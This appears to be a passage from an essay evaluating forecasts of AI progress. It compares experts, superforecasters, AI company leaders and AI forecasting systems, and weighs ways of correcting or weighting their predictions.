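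At the opposite extreme, suppose a single advance in language models drives all four results, so that whenever AI achieves the least likely one, it also achieves the other three. The chance of all four is then the chance of the least likely one, Olympiad gold. The experts put that at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7. Someone who started by weighting the two groups equally would end up giving the experts about 79% of the weight.

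The right figure is somewhere between 3.7 and 65. It is probably closer to 3.7 because, although the four tests measure different abilities, the same companies reached all four results by improving the same kind of model. Even 3.7 may be too generous to the experts, because these percentages are the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. A stricter calculation would use the chance each group gave to scores very close to the actual one.

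A high ratio also doesn't make the experts good forecasters of AI. It shows only that the superforecasters were further off.

### Moving every date earlier

If researchers keep predicting progress in language and mathematics too late, their dates could be moved earlier. The test of shifted dates on the 2016 survey supports doing this for language but not for games and robots. How far to move them is also unclear, because Hypermind's crowd was about three years late on MATH, while the median researcher in 2024 was about 28 years late on famous open problems.

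Forecasts from the same people can also need opposite corrections. AI Digest's respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, their forecast was 20 points too low. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, they expected 88% and the best score was 81%. Raising all three forecasts by enough to fix the Cybench one would have made the other two less accurate.

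*AI 2027* is a useful check on overcorrection because it predicted much faster progress than nearly everyone else expected. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They scored each measure by its pace, so one that rose half as far as predicted in the time allowed would score 50%. They estimated that progress overall ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, when they had more data.

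That average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the model behind the scenario or the published curve, which contained an error. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% on the original data, although Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure.

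At 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a development the scenario puts two years away takes about three years and one month. At 75%, it takes two years and eight months. These errors are small compared with the decades by which researchers misjudged mathematics, but they come from predicting progress that was too fast rather than too slow. A reader who had concluded that all AI forecasts are too slow and moved the dates in *AI 2027* earlier would have made them less accurate.

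Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, as Todd and the superforecasters did, so adjusting 2026 forecasts for the errors made in 2022 may overcorrect.

### Weighting by field or seniority

The professional groups on the LEAP panel made similar forecasts, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI and AI company employees' reputation for believing in it. When *Introducing LEAP* compared the groups in pairs, question by question, only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Groups that make the same forecasts will be equally accurate, so weighting them differently would change almost nothing.

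This finding may not extend to the people with the most inside knowledge. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 knew something the others did not, the group's median could easily hide it.

Seniority made no clear difference in the 2016 survey either. Grace and colleagues tested whether citations, years since starting a PhD, and region predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. Their results imply that someone one standard deviation above average in citations expected a wait about 10% shorter, while someone equally far above average in seniority expected one about 10% longer. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

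Where respondents had studied mattered far more. Those with a first degree from North America predicted waits nearly three times as long as those with one from Asia, even after allowing for seniority and citations. The combined forecast was 74 years (2090) for the North American group and 30 years (2046) for the Asian group.

Nobody can score either date yet, so these differences show only what people expected, not who was right. In 2023, respondents from all regions together gave 2047, close to what the Asian-educated group had said seven years earlier. The field's move toward that group's view is encouraging for the group but doesn't prove it correct. Scoring the milestone forecasts by seniority would test whether seniority improves accuracy, but so few people answered each milestone question that the result would be mostly noise. The survey is also a weak test of long experience, because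 its median respondent had been in the field for only six years.

### Weighting by past accuracy

Giving more weight to people who have been right before has the best general evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. By scoring the forecasts, its organizers identified people and methods that did much better than simple baselines. Weighting by track record also considerably improved Metaculus's AI forecasts.

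A forecaster's track record needs to come from questions about AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, points out that superforecasting ability in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to others. The XPT's superforecasters are an example.

Even a good record on AI questions can reflect temperament instead of skill. Suppose 100 people know nothing about AI, and 50 are optimists who always predict that it will reach the next benchmark score while 50 are pessimists who always predict that it won't. If one advance carries AI past the target scores on four benchmarks, the optimists will have perfect records without any insight. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 has this weakness, because progress was fast and anyone who habitually expected fast progress did well.

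*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on events six to 24 months away, with separate scores for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would provide more results for judging forecasters. They would also need questions about areas where AI might disappoint, such as household robots or the accuracy of medical software, to identify forecasters who are always optimistic.

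Short-run accuracy can't yet settle arguments about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

So the superforecasters' failures on AI benchmarks, and the AI experts' better forecasts, shouldn't change how credible we find either group's estimates of long-run risk. They also don't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods, since only four of the resolved questions were about AI test scores and nobody knows which long-run estimates are right. The tournament's questions with 2030 deadlines will at least show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over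 eight.

### Asking for numbers and stakes

In 2022, Steinhardt based his low opinion of AI experts' forecasts on informal conversations. When AI experts gave probability distributions in the XPT, with some payment for accuracy, they did better than the superforecasters. Steinhardt attributes this to the extra effort, and adds that experts who agree to make formal forecasts may be better informed than those who don't. On either explanation, a casual remark is weak evidence of what an expert would predict after some thought.

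But Hypermind's forecasters competed for prizes too, and did worse. Prizes can motivate forecasters to take a question seriously without teaching them anything about language models, and someone wins the prize even if everyone in the contest makes the same mistake.

Precise questions about benchmark scores cover only part of what a government or employer wants to know. Vaguer forecasts may address what people care about, but graders disagree about whether they came true. *AI 2027* predicted that AI systems would work more like employees in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judge this fairly accurate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed.

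### Listening to people at the frontier

Company leaders see results before the public does, and they know what their laboratories are about to attempt. But they also benefit from impressing investors and recruits. Todd thinks a simple discount would have worked well over the past 18 months. If a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

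Their record looks worse on AI Forecast Ledger. By September 2026, the site had settled five prominent predictions and counted only one as correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold. The four misses were Altman's prediction about agents, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Hinton's about radiologists. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so these aren't a fair sample of what insiders expect. It also grades each prediction at its deadline, so one that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that is decades off. Todd's rule allows for such delays, so the same leaders can look reliable by his rule and unreliable on the site.

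Todd's rule has weaknesses too. He derived it in hindsight, from a period when AI advanced unusually fast. It would have failed badly on driverless cars. Tripling the wait Musk predicted for a million Tesla robotaxis would have put them on the streets by about 2024, but Tesla had no such fleet by then.

For more distant forecasts, the rule gives a range too wide to guide most plans. In January 2025, Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Allowing up to three times as long extends that to the end of 2033, which is still far earlier than 2050, LEAP's median expert date for a similar but not identical standard. Readers therefore can't settle the disagreement between executives and experts by discounting the executives' forecasts for commercial hype, even heavily.

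### AI systems as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts themselves. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems for probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half the questions come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from prediction platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against its 0.101. It also cited a recent disagreement over how long AI would take to catch up. The statistician Nate Silver gave it 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen gave it one or two.

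Cowen was much closer. By July 2026, several systems had reached parity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the institute's trend line had pointed to parity in about November 2026, so it too was slightly late.

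Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the old data grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices, which they may see on questions from prediction platforms. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as the market.

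Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus's ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Individually, people still did slightly better, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. Combining forecasts did not guarantee accuracy. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points because the weak systems diluted the good ones.

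This success hasn't yet extended to forecasting AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI an anomaly, a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before the Navier–Stokes proof. Well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes miss like this, but this miss resembles many earlier ones by people. Some experts Alexander consulted doubt that AI poses any special problem for forecasting.

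AI systems could plausibly repeat human forecasters' mistakes about AI progress. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that their greatest advantage is the ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. That helps on most subjects, but human forecasters who relied on base rates were often far too cautious about AI progress, and a machine that looks up more base rates won't necessarily do better. AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers could build up a long record of their forecasts about AI within a year or two. But many of those answers would depend on the same assumption about how fast language models improve, so they would be right or wrong together.
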